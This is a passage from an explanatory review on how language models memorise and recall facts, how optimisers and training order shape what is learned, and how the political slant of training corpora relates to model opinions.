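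*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorization. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained $64\times11=704$ bits. To measure how much a model had memorized, the researchers took the total bits in its training strings and subtracted the bits needed to encode those strings with the model's help. They increased the number of strings until this difference stopped growing. For their largest listed model, with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, the amount in about 36,000 strings.

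The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted any information that makes the training text easier to predict, even if a model couldn't use it to answer a question. Both figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could hold, because training may not find the best parameter settings. Neither is a universal constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the Morris method to a task with random labels and obtained only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

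By these ceilings, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model should have room for several billion facts, yet it did poorly on PopQA's often obscure questions. Real training text is far less favourable to storing facts than a set of repeated biographies. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is only about 0.002 bits per training token. Most of what the model retains has to be patterns that apply across many texts, and a single mention of a fact competes for capacity with everything else in the corpus.

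Allen-Zhu and Li found that repetition protects useful facts from being crowded out by junk text. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Labeling the useful text with its source, much as a web address would, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, because the model learned to prioritize that source without being told it was useful.

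A model's capacity to memorise facts grows roughly in proportion to its size, even when the facts are real. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found a linear relationship for facts from Wikidata, a public database, but also found that models struggle to memorise infrequent facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites that paper's estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

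### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If facts take up parameters, a model's score on a test of obscure facts should roughly indicate its size. Li built such a test from 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many are about the year an institution was founded, or a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of work. Reasoning helps little with such questions. Li scored 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and size explained 91% of the variation in their accuracy ($R^2=0.91$). Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

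Newer models knew hardly more facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain was about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning. Developers have learned to build smaller models that reason well but, on this evidence, not to store more facts in the same number of parameters.

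Li's test also compared total parameters with active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. The two differ in mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. Among 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for active parameters. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token but lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity. Facts seem to be spread over all the experts, so a model can store many facts while using little computation for each token.

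The 91% figure partly reflects how Li chose the questions. Li set each question's level using six reference models, ordered roughly by size, and dropped about 15% of candidates because a larger model failed where a smaller one succeeded. This selection favours a close link between size and score. Holding out each model in turn barely changed the fit, but that check doesn't remove the selection effect, because the questions stay the same. Scores on SimpleQA, a factual test that Li didn't build, had a similar relationship with size ($R^2=0.90$), although for only ten models.

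The estimate for a single model is coarse, with a 90% prediction interval from about a third of the estimated size to three times it. Refusals also make it less accurate because they count as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions at one of the harder levels, while its predecessor declined 15%. Li, the paper's only author, revised the scoring after two outside readers found that the code did not match the description.

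Li's data also implies that an entity's fame helps a model learn a fact only so far as people repeat that particular fact. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Among entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%.

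### Facts seen only once

Even a model with unlimited parameters would make mistakes about facts that its corpus barely mentions or leaves out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the earlier proof about facts that appear once to cover questions and the option of answering "I don't know". Its main example is birthdays, which can't be worked out from anything else about a person.

The argument uses Alan Turing's estimate of the probability of meeting something new. Suppose a corpus contains many statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The next birthday statement from the same source would then have about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday has not yet appeared. A base model that matches the corpus will make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It has no information about the right date, and there are 364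 wrong ones for each person, so nearly all of these statements are false.

The theorem states this as a lower bound on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears only once, $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If $N$ is 100 million, $\text{sr}$ is 20%, each question has 364 possible wrong dates and the model is perfectly calibrated, the corrections are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate is at least 18%.

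The result holds only if the facts are arbitrary, the questions come from the same distribution as in training, and the model is well calibrated. The proof also assumes that the corpus contains no errors and states each fact in one way. Relaxing either assumption would probably increase the model's errors. In experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found the expected relationship between facts seen once, calibration and false statements, but the coefficients varied greatly with the model and the data.

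The bound also doesn't apply to every language model. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would predict text poorly. Post-training can move a model toward admitting ignorance instead of guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that common benchmarks discourage this because they give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains.

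*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the first version of the proof, concluded that there is no statistical reason for models to make errors about facts that usually appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles. Smith and colleagues still found many false references. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns information missing from the data, and a model with too few parameters can lose information that the data contained.

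### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

However, a model may encode a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Some gave the model a context like the one in which the fact originally appeared and tested whether it could complete the statement. Others asked for the fact directly, in different wordings and in both directions (for example, the capital of a given country and the country that has a given capital). They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete the statement in context.

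Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when asked directly. They encoded less popular facts almost as often as popular ones, and the two groups differed mainly in how often the models recalled them. When the models could write out their reasoning first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not state directly, compared with 5–15% of the facts they had not encoded. Smaller models from the Gemma 3 family had a much larger share of failures on facts they had not encoded.

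The tests by Smith and colleagues and by Li measured what models can state on request, which may be considerably less than what they store. A weakly stored fact might need a longer cue to overcome the interference, which would also fit Carlini and colleagues' finding that longer prompts draw out more memorised text. But the encoding test may overstate what models store, because the surrounding passage can help a model guess. All the facts also came from Wikipedia, so even the "rare" ones were prominent enough for an encyclopaedia. In Li's test, reasoning added only 2.3 points on average and nothing at the most obscure level, where the facts are more likely to be missing from the model altogether.

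### Geographic gaps

Facts about some countries are much rarer in web text than facts about others, so models should recall them less well, and tests support this. *BRoverbs* (2025) describes WorldBench, a test based on World Bank statistics, in which models made more errors about poorer countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. WorldBench uses the same kinds of statistic for every country, which makes the comparison fairer than most. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* reports a similar test in which models recalled notable events in the United States better than those in France or Brazil. It also cites an audit in which material from South America made up less than 0.2% of text, video and speech datasets on average.

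The gap extends to spatial knowledge. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), models reconstructed travel routes up to 50% less well in Africa than in North America. GPT-4.1 did unexpectedly well in South Asia, mostly on hiking trails in Bhutan, perhaps because hikers write about them in detail. Models' knowledge can also vary between countries that share a language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on regional vocabulary. They generally scored highest on Spain's, although the differences between countries depended on whether the questions were yes-or-no or multiple choice.

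A larger model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap between common and rare topics. In the table of predicted scores above, the gap between climate change and bed nets grows from 0.18 at 8 billion parameters to 0.32 at 70 billion, then shrinks only slightly, to 0.29, at 405 billion. Climate change, the common topic, improves first, and bed nets start to catch up only when climate change nears the maximum score. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size it tested did worst on African and Asian content.

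On the same benchmark, however, models did best on South American content. If South America is as scarce in training data as the audit indicates, corpus share alone can't explain that result. The South American sample was small, and its questions may have been easier. An overall score can also hide such regional differences when most questions cover one region, as in *ListQA*, where 78% are about North America.

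### Looking facts up

With retrieval, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, so the model can read a fact it hasn't stored. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found in 2022 that this makes accuracy less dependent on how often the training corpus mentions a subject. Similarly, in the filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, models trained without a subject could still answer questions about it from a passage in the prompt.

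The gain from web search on current tests is substantial but varies by model. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that in Google's FACTS tests of December 2025, GPT-5 scored 55.8% on questions it had to answer from memory and about 77% on questions for which it could search the web. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two sets contain different questions, so these differences only roughly measure the benefit of search. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory questions and 55% fewer on the search questions.

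Recall from memory has also continued to improve. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed in April was 57%, for GPT-5.5. The improvement is probably larger than 22 points, because the new version of the test removed questions that had become too easy. The developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from more parameters and how much from better data, better recall or longer reasoning.

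A model's accuracy is separate from how often it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score, which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it declines or answers partially. The lowest rate was 4%, for a version of Gemini 4.

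How a test treats refusals can considerably change how much a model appears to know. On Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 originally declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that there was no penalty for guessing, and the average refusal rate among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

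With retrieval, a model needs only one document that a search can find, rather than many mentions in its training data. This helps greatly with a topic like rural school dropout, where a few dozen papers exist but appear too rarely in training data for most models to recall them. It helps much less with places and groups that are poorly documented online, because a fact with no page online is missing from both the training corpus and the search results.

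## Do the optimiser and the order of training change what is learned?

Most facts appear only a few times during a model's training, so it matters how much the model learns from each mention. This depends partly on the optimiser and partly on when in training the mention comes.

### Why rare tokens are hard for gradient descent

The simplest optimiser is gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how quickly the loss would change if that parameter changed, and gradient descent moves every parameter in proportion to it. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use a toy problem to explain why this works badly on text. Each token $k$ has one parameter of its own, which starts at a distance $w_k^{(0)}$ from its best value, and makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the corpus. After $t$ steps of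 size $\eta$, the remaining distance is:

$$w_k^{(t)}=(1-\eta\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

If the step size is far above $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the most common token's share of the text, that token's parameter overshoots. Suppose the most common token makes up 10% of the text and a rare one 0.01%. With a step size of 10, the common token's parameter reaches its best value in a single step, while the rare token's parameter moves only 0.1% of the remaining distance per step, so it needs about 4,600 steps to cover 99% of the distance.

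This matters because rare tokens together make up much of the text. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, tokens outside the 1,000 most common make up about a third of the text, although each appears no more than once per 11,400 tokens on average.

Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. In the toy problem this cancels $\pi_k$, so the parameters for rare and common tokens move at about the same speed. Kunstner and colleagues found the same contrast when training a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. They also reproduced the problem with images by adding about 10,000 rare classes to a set of handwritten digits, which suggests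 that the imbalance itself is a cause. They don't claim it is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

### How Muon treats strong and weak directions

Adam and its variant AdamW were the default for nearly a decade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models whose developers have since adopted Muon. Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, and Muon updates each matrix as a whole. It adds up recent gradients into a momentum matrix $B$, then splits $B$ into separate directions by singular value decomposition:

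$$B=USV^\top=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_iv_i^\top$ is a direction in which the matrix could change, and $s_i$ is its strength. Muon discards the strengths and steps along $UV^\top=\sum_i u_iv_i^\top$, so the matrix changes equally in strong and weak directions. In practice, Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications, because the exact decomposition is too slow to compute at every step.

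This could help with rare facts. A matrix can store facts by turning one vector, such as "capital of France", into another, such as "Paris". At the start of training, the gradient is roughly a sum with one term for each fact, weighted by the fact's frequency. If the vectors for different facts are at right angles, the strengths $s_i$ are those frequencies. Gradient descent then moves the matrix 1,000 times as far for a fact that appears 1,000 times as often as another, while Muon moves it equally far for both. Adam rescales each number in the matrix separately, which evens out learning less reliably because each fact is spread over many numbers and shares them with other facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, prove for a one-layer model that Adam can learn facts evenly or very unevenly, depending on how their vectors are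 arranged. Muon learns them evenly whenever the vectors for different facts are at right angles.

Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of a real language model benefit from Muon. In each layer, query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens to draw on, value and output matrices carry information from those tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Earlier research had located stored facts mainly in the value and output matrices and the feed-forward network. Wang and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models of two designs on FineWeb, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. One design has an extra "gate" matrix in the feed-forward network. The table gives the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps.

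| Matrices trained with Muon | Ungated design | Gated design |
|---|---|---|
| None (all Adam) | 3.92 | 3.88 |
| Query and key | 3.89 | 3.85 |
| Value and output | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.59 | 3.53 |
| All of these | 3.57 | 3.51 |

Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave about 95% of the full gain. Using it for the query and key matrices helped little, although they contain as many parameters as the value and output matrices.

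To test rare facts directly, Wang and colleagues trained models of the same size on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon, Adam and gradient descent all came close to perfect accuracy on the most common people. Muon did much better than Adam on the rarest people, and gradient descent did worst. Adam's results also varied more between runs.

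### How many facts one step can store

The proof by Wang and colleagues requires at least as many dimensions as facts, whereas real models store far more facts than they have dimensions. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, drop this requirement. They give each fact random vectors with $d$ dimensions, let the facts' frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent $\alpha$, and count a fact as recovered if the right answer gets the highest score. With a large enough batch of examples, the number of facts recovered in the first step grows as:

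$$\text{Muon: } d^{\,1+\frac{1}{2\alpha}}\qquad\qquad \text{gradient descent: } d^{\,\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

For $d=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=1.2$, this gives about 17,800 facts for Muon and 18 for gradient descent. That value of $\alpha$ is close to the exponent of 1.23 that Smith and colleagues estimated for scholarly concepts. Kim and colleagues also derive formulas for later steps under a simplified update, and the rest of this table is calculated from those formulas.

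| Step | Muon | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,800 | 18 |
| 2 | 95,000 | 320 |
| 3 | 254,000 | 5,600 |
| 4 | 449,000 | 49,000 |
| 5 | 627,000 | 172,000 |

Both optimisers approach the same ceiling of about $d^2$, or one million facts, so Muon's advantage falls from 1,000-fold to less than fourfold. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which are large at this size, so the table shows relative rates, not actual counts. With a batch of 1,000 examples, Muon's first step would recover only about 320 facts, because rarer facts would usually be missing from the batch. The theorem compares Muon with plain gradient descent, which is a weaker baseline than Adam.

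### Faster learning or different learning?

Even if Muon only reaches the same result sooner, its speed on rare facts affects how many of them the model knows when training stops, because any fact not learned by then stays missing.

Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on whether the comparison holds data or training time equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on small language and image models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, AdamW did better on the language models, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. The tests used reference versions of the optimisers on a single chip, and large developers can reduce that overhead. The equal-data comparison is more relevant for a language with little text.

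Researchers also dispute why Muon works. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser, Kaon, that replaces the strengths $s_i$ with random numbers. It nearly matched Muon's loss on small GPT-2 models, so exactly equal steps aren't necessary. Removing only the strongest directions improved on gradient descent but did not match Muon. Kaon's random strengths still stop common items from dominating, so its result is compatible with the account of rare facts. However, Shumaylov and colleagues measured overall loss, not accuracy on rare items.

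The clearest evidence that an optimiser can change what a model learns, and not only how fast, comes from toy tasks. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits, each with an added bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. They then tested the classifiers on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed. After training on identical data, the classifier trained with gradient descent relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. They attribute this to gradient descent learning features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them all together. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than gradient descent, reversing the earlier result.

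Learning everything at once can also keep a model from learning what different cases have in common. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to count in a circle from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The one trained with gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but the one trained with Muon performed poorly on this step. Muon may therefore help a model store separate facts while making it less likely to find a rule that connects them. This comparison is hard to repeat at full scale because nobody yet knows how to train large language models stably with plain gradient descent.

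### Does the optimiser affect social bias?

The closest evidence comes from classifiers. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent. One task was to label online comments as toxic or not, using data in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of gender, race or religion. A classifier can rely on this correlation and wrongly flag harmless comments that mention these topics. Training with Adam gave higher accuracy on the group of comments where each classifier did worst, and the same was true on three other datasets.

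However, the direction of the effect varies. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also used one of those datasets, the celebrity photographs in CelebA, but found smaller accuracy gaps between groups with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam. On Fitz17k, a set of images of skin conditions, Adam did better. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) found that AdamW did not remove the delay in learning about a minority group of images. When the minority made up 1% of the data, models needed 220–465% extra training to catch up on it, depending on the model.

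None of these studies tested whether the optimiser changes the political or social slant of a language model's answers. The work on Muon and rare items doesn't answer this, because it measures loss and factual recall, mostly in models with well under a billion parameters. Learning rare text better might strengthen minority viewpoints, or rare stereotypes, or neither. A proper test would require training several models with each optimiser on the same corpus, since the random seed can also affect the result.

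### Does later text count for more?

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions at chosen points in training, repeating some of these texts up to 256 times. The finished model had not memorised the texts when they were inserted only in the first quarter of training. Intermediate checkpoints show that it had learned some of them and then forgotten them. A model that saw the texts only in the last quarter memorised more of them than a model that saw them spread over the whole run.

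AdamW's update rule explains part of this. At each step it shrinks every parameter slightly, so the effect of earlier updates fades. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use the fact that the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates. The weight of the update from step $i$, in a run of $T$ steps, is:

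$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of step $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shrinking. The product makes old updates count for less, but developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the last updates small too. The text with the most influence therefore often comes shortly before the end.

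Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, placing 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. In one set of runs, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. These models predicted code best when the code-rich text came before that drop rather than at the end. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction between data order and learning rate. Adding more curated text in the last 10% of training gave the best benchmark score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually.

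Many developers now save selected text for a late stage of training, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. If the learning rate is still high enough, that text influences the model more than its share of the corpus suggests.

Besides recency, the stage of training may matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites work in which models absorbed training data most readily 10–20% of the way through training. The order of training can also affect a model's internal representations. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages on different material, and the average representations for the six stages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

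### What repeated passes do

Developers who run short of good text can train on it more than once. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), the usual rule of thumb is that the benefit shrinks after about four passes, although Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

The best number of passes over the training data depends on the text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated a fixed set of mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text one to seven times and filled the rest of the training budget with fresh web pages. Loss on new mathematical text was lowest after about five passes, while loss on the other three kinds of text was lowest after fewer. The best number of passes was higher for more predictable text, and its correlation with the lowest loss was −0.94. Their explanation is that each pass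 teaches the model more of the real pattern but also more of the accidental details, and the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

Repeating a small part of the training data can make a language model worse at predicting new text. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, drew 90% of the training tokens from fresh documents and 10% from a smaller pool that they repeated. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times, which raised the loss on new text to that of a model trained on fresh text with only two-thirds of the compute. A medium-sized pool does the most damage because it is repeated often enough for the model to memorise it and is large enough for this to use up capacity. A tiny pool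 takes up little capacity even if the model memorises it, and a large pool repeated a few times is almost as good as fresh text.

This can be reconciled with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models need hundreds of exposures to store facts at full capacity, because a fact can recur in many documents without any document being repeated. The *Hubble* experiments support this distinction between repeating a fact and repeating a document. When Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies of biographies with paraphrases, their model with 8 billion parameters became better at giving details about a person from the name alone, at least for the most repeated biographies. Rewording a rare fact is therefore probably a better way to teach it than copying the same page.

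### Compression after training

Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning removes some parameters. Both would be expected to erase weakly stored facts first, and these are mostly rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that quantisation to 8 bits did not reduce their models' maximum capacity for storing facts. But the models reached that capacity on facts they had seen 1,000 times, so the result doesn't show whether facts seen only a few times survive quantisation, and it doesn't cover pruning.

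## Does the slant of a corpus become the slant of the model?

A model can pick up opinions as well as facts from its training text. Models tend to lean the same way as their corpora, and researchers have changed a model's slant by changing the text it trains on. But the size of the effect is hard to predict. In one experiment, text that portrayed AI systems as well behaved greatly changed a model's answers, while the same amount of text that portrayed them as badly behaved had little effect.

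Much of the evidence is correlational. If a corpus and a model both favour stricter environmental rules, the corpus may be the cause, but the developers may also have chosen example answers that lean the same way, or the wording of the test questions may encourage agreement. A match across many issues makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't rule out these other causes.

### Political text in open corpora

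In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political leaning of the data used to train the open models OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled roughly 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each dataset and used the language model Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the "neutral" documents have no political content.

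| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | OLMo 2, pre-training | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2, last part of pre-training | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| SFT-mix | OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| DPO-mix | OLMo 2, preference optimisation | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

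Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 2.3 to 12, but 93–98% of documents are neither. The highest ratio, from the fine-tuning sample, is the least certain because that sample contained only 242 right-leaning documents.

The classifier's errors could inflate the left surplus. On 900 news articles labelled by people, it correctly identified 66% of the left-leaning articles and the same share of the right-leaning ones, and it seldom confused the two. But it labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles as left-leaning and only 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Nearly all the documents in a corpus are neutral, so false positives in that proportion could by themselves produce ratios like those of the four pre-training datasets. The error rates must be much lower on ordinary web pages, because the classifier labelled only 3–5% of all pre-training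 documents as left-leaning, but the errors may be just as lopsided.

Ceron and colleagues therefore ran a check without the classifier. They counted documents from news outlets with known political leanings, and weighted the counts because about 74% of the outlets on their list lean left. After weighting, left-leaning outlets still supplied 59% of these documents in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65% in Dolmino. The surplus is probably real, but this check puts it at 1.5–1.9 to 1. Even equal counts might not make a corpus neutral, depending on what neutrality means.

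The left-leaning and right-leaning documents also come from different kinds of sources. In Dolma, *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* are the largest sources of left-leaning text, while right-leaning text comes more often from blogs and online communities. In Dolmino, which has stricter quality filters, the right-leaning documents come almost entirely from blogs, and the more prominent other sources include two fundamentalist Christian sites. A model trained on this data may therefore learn a less mainstream version of conservative opinion than of liberal opinion.

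### How closely do models match their corpora?

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put 72 versions of each statement to each model, 30 times each, and counted how often the model agreed ($A$) and disagreed ($D$):

$$S=\frac{A-D}{A+D}$$

A stance of 1 means the model always agreed, and −1 means it always disagreed. The researchers combined these stances into a score for each of eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. They gave each dataset a similar score based on how many of its documents supported or opposed the policy. The scores of models and datasets correlated at 0.87 on average.

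That is a strong correlation, but a single correlation of 0.87 across only eight policies has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.98. The document scores are also noisy, since the classifier that produced them had an average F1 score of 65 out of 100, with a low of 53 on law and order. And a correlation compares only the pattern across policies. It would still be 0.87 if every model's score moved the same distance to the right, so it doesn't show that a model is as left-leaning as its corpus.

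The corpora are also too similar to show whether each model's slant comes from its own corpus. Dolma's scores correlate at 0.99 with The Pile's. The OLMo 2 base model correlates at 0.88 with Dolma, so it must correlate at between 0.80 and 0.94 with The Pile, Pythia's training corpus. The models may share the general slant of English web text.

The pre-training corpora oppose an "open foreign policy", while the models support it. This apparent mismatch probably comes from the test. Ceron and colleagues found that the test statements on this policy are mostly about the European Union, whereas the documents in the corpora are mostly about subjects such as the Middle East, Russia's war in Ukraine and American trade.

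In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) added a comparison with public opinion, using 32 US Supreme Court cases. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. In one about Covid limits on religious gatherings, for example, 53.6% of respondents sided with the Court (77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats). Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models. They also searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. On a sample of 80 documents, these ratings correlated at 0.68 with human ones.

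The answers of two versions of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. Even at the higher figure, the corpus accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the model's answers across cases. A significance test showed that both versions and GPT-4o were closer to three of the corpora than to the surveyed groups.

The results for the other models were less clear. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters correlated at 0.53 with a corpus similar to its own and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, and the multilingual model BLOOMZ did not correlate significantly with its corpora. Only the OLMo models were trained on the exact corpus they were compared with. OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data, so its match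 with three public corpora also suggests a slant common to much of the web.

### Training on partisan text

Experiments can test for a causal effect by changing the training text and keeping everything else the same. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), an influential early example, continued pre-training two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six sets of text of similar size. There was a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning set from news outlets, and the same three from Reddit. The paper then scored the models with the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to place a person on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

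When Feng and colleagues trained models on additional political text, left-leaning text generally moved them to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest change they highlight was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side of the scale, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most of the other shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. Feng and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of extra text can't easily undo what a model has learned from a much larger corpus.

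They also divided their text by date into "pre-Trump" and "post-Trump" sets. In most cases RoBERTa ended up further from the political centre after training on the later text, which fits the growing polarisation of American news and social media.

A stricter test of the effect of date would be to train a model from scratch only on text written before a chosen year, so that its corpus could not be the source of any opinion first expressed later. But much less text survives from earlier periods, and it comes from a narrower range of authors, so the model would differ from a modern one in more than the date of its text. Developers would also have to keep modern views out of the example answers used in post-training.

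### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most extensive study of a real-world source of slant. It examines whether governments that control their country's media also influence language models, even models they don't regulate. Five of its six studies are about China, and the last compares 37 other countries.

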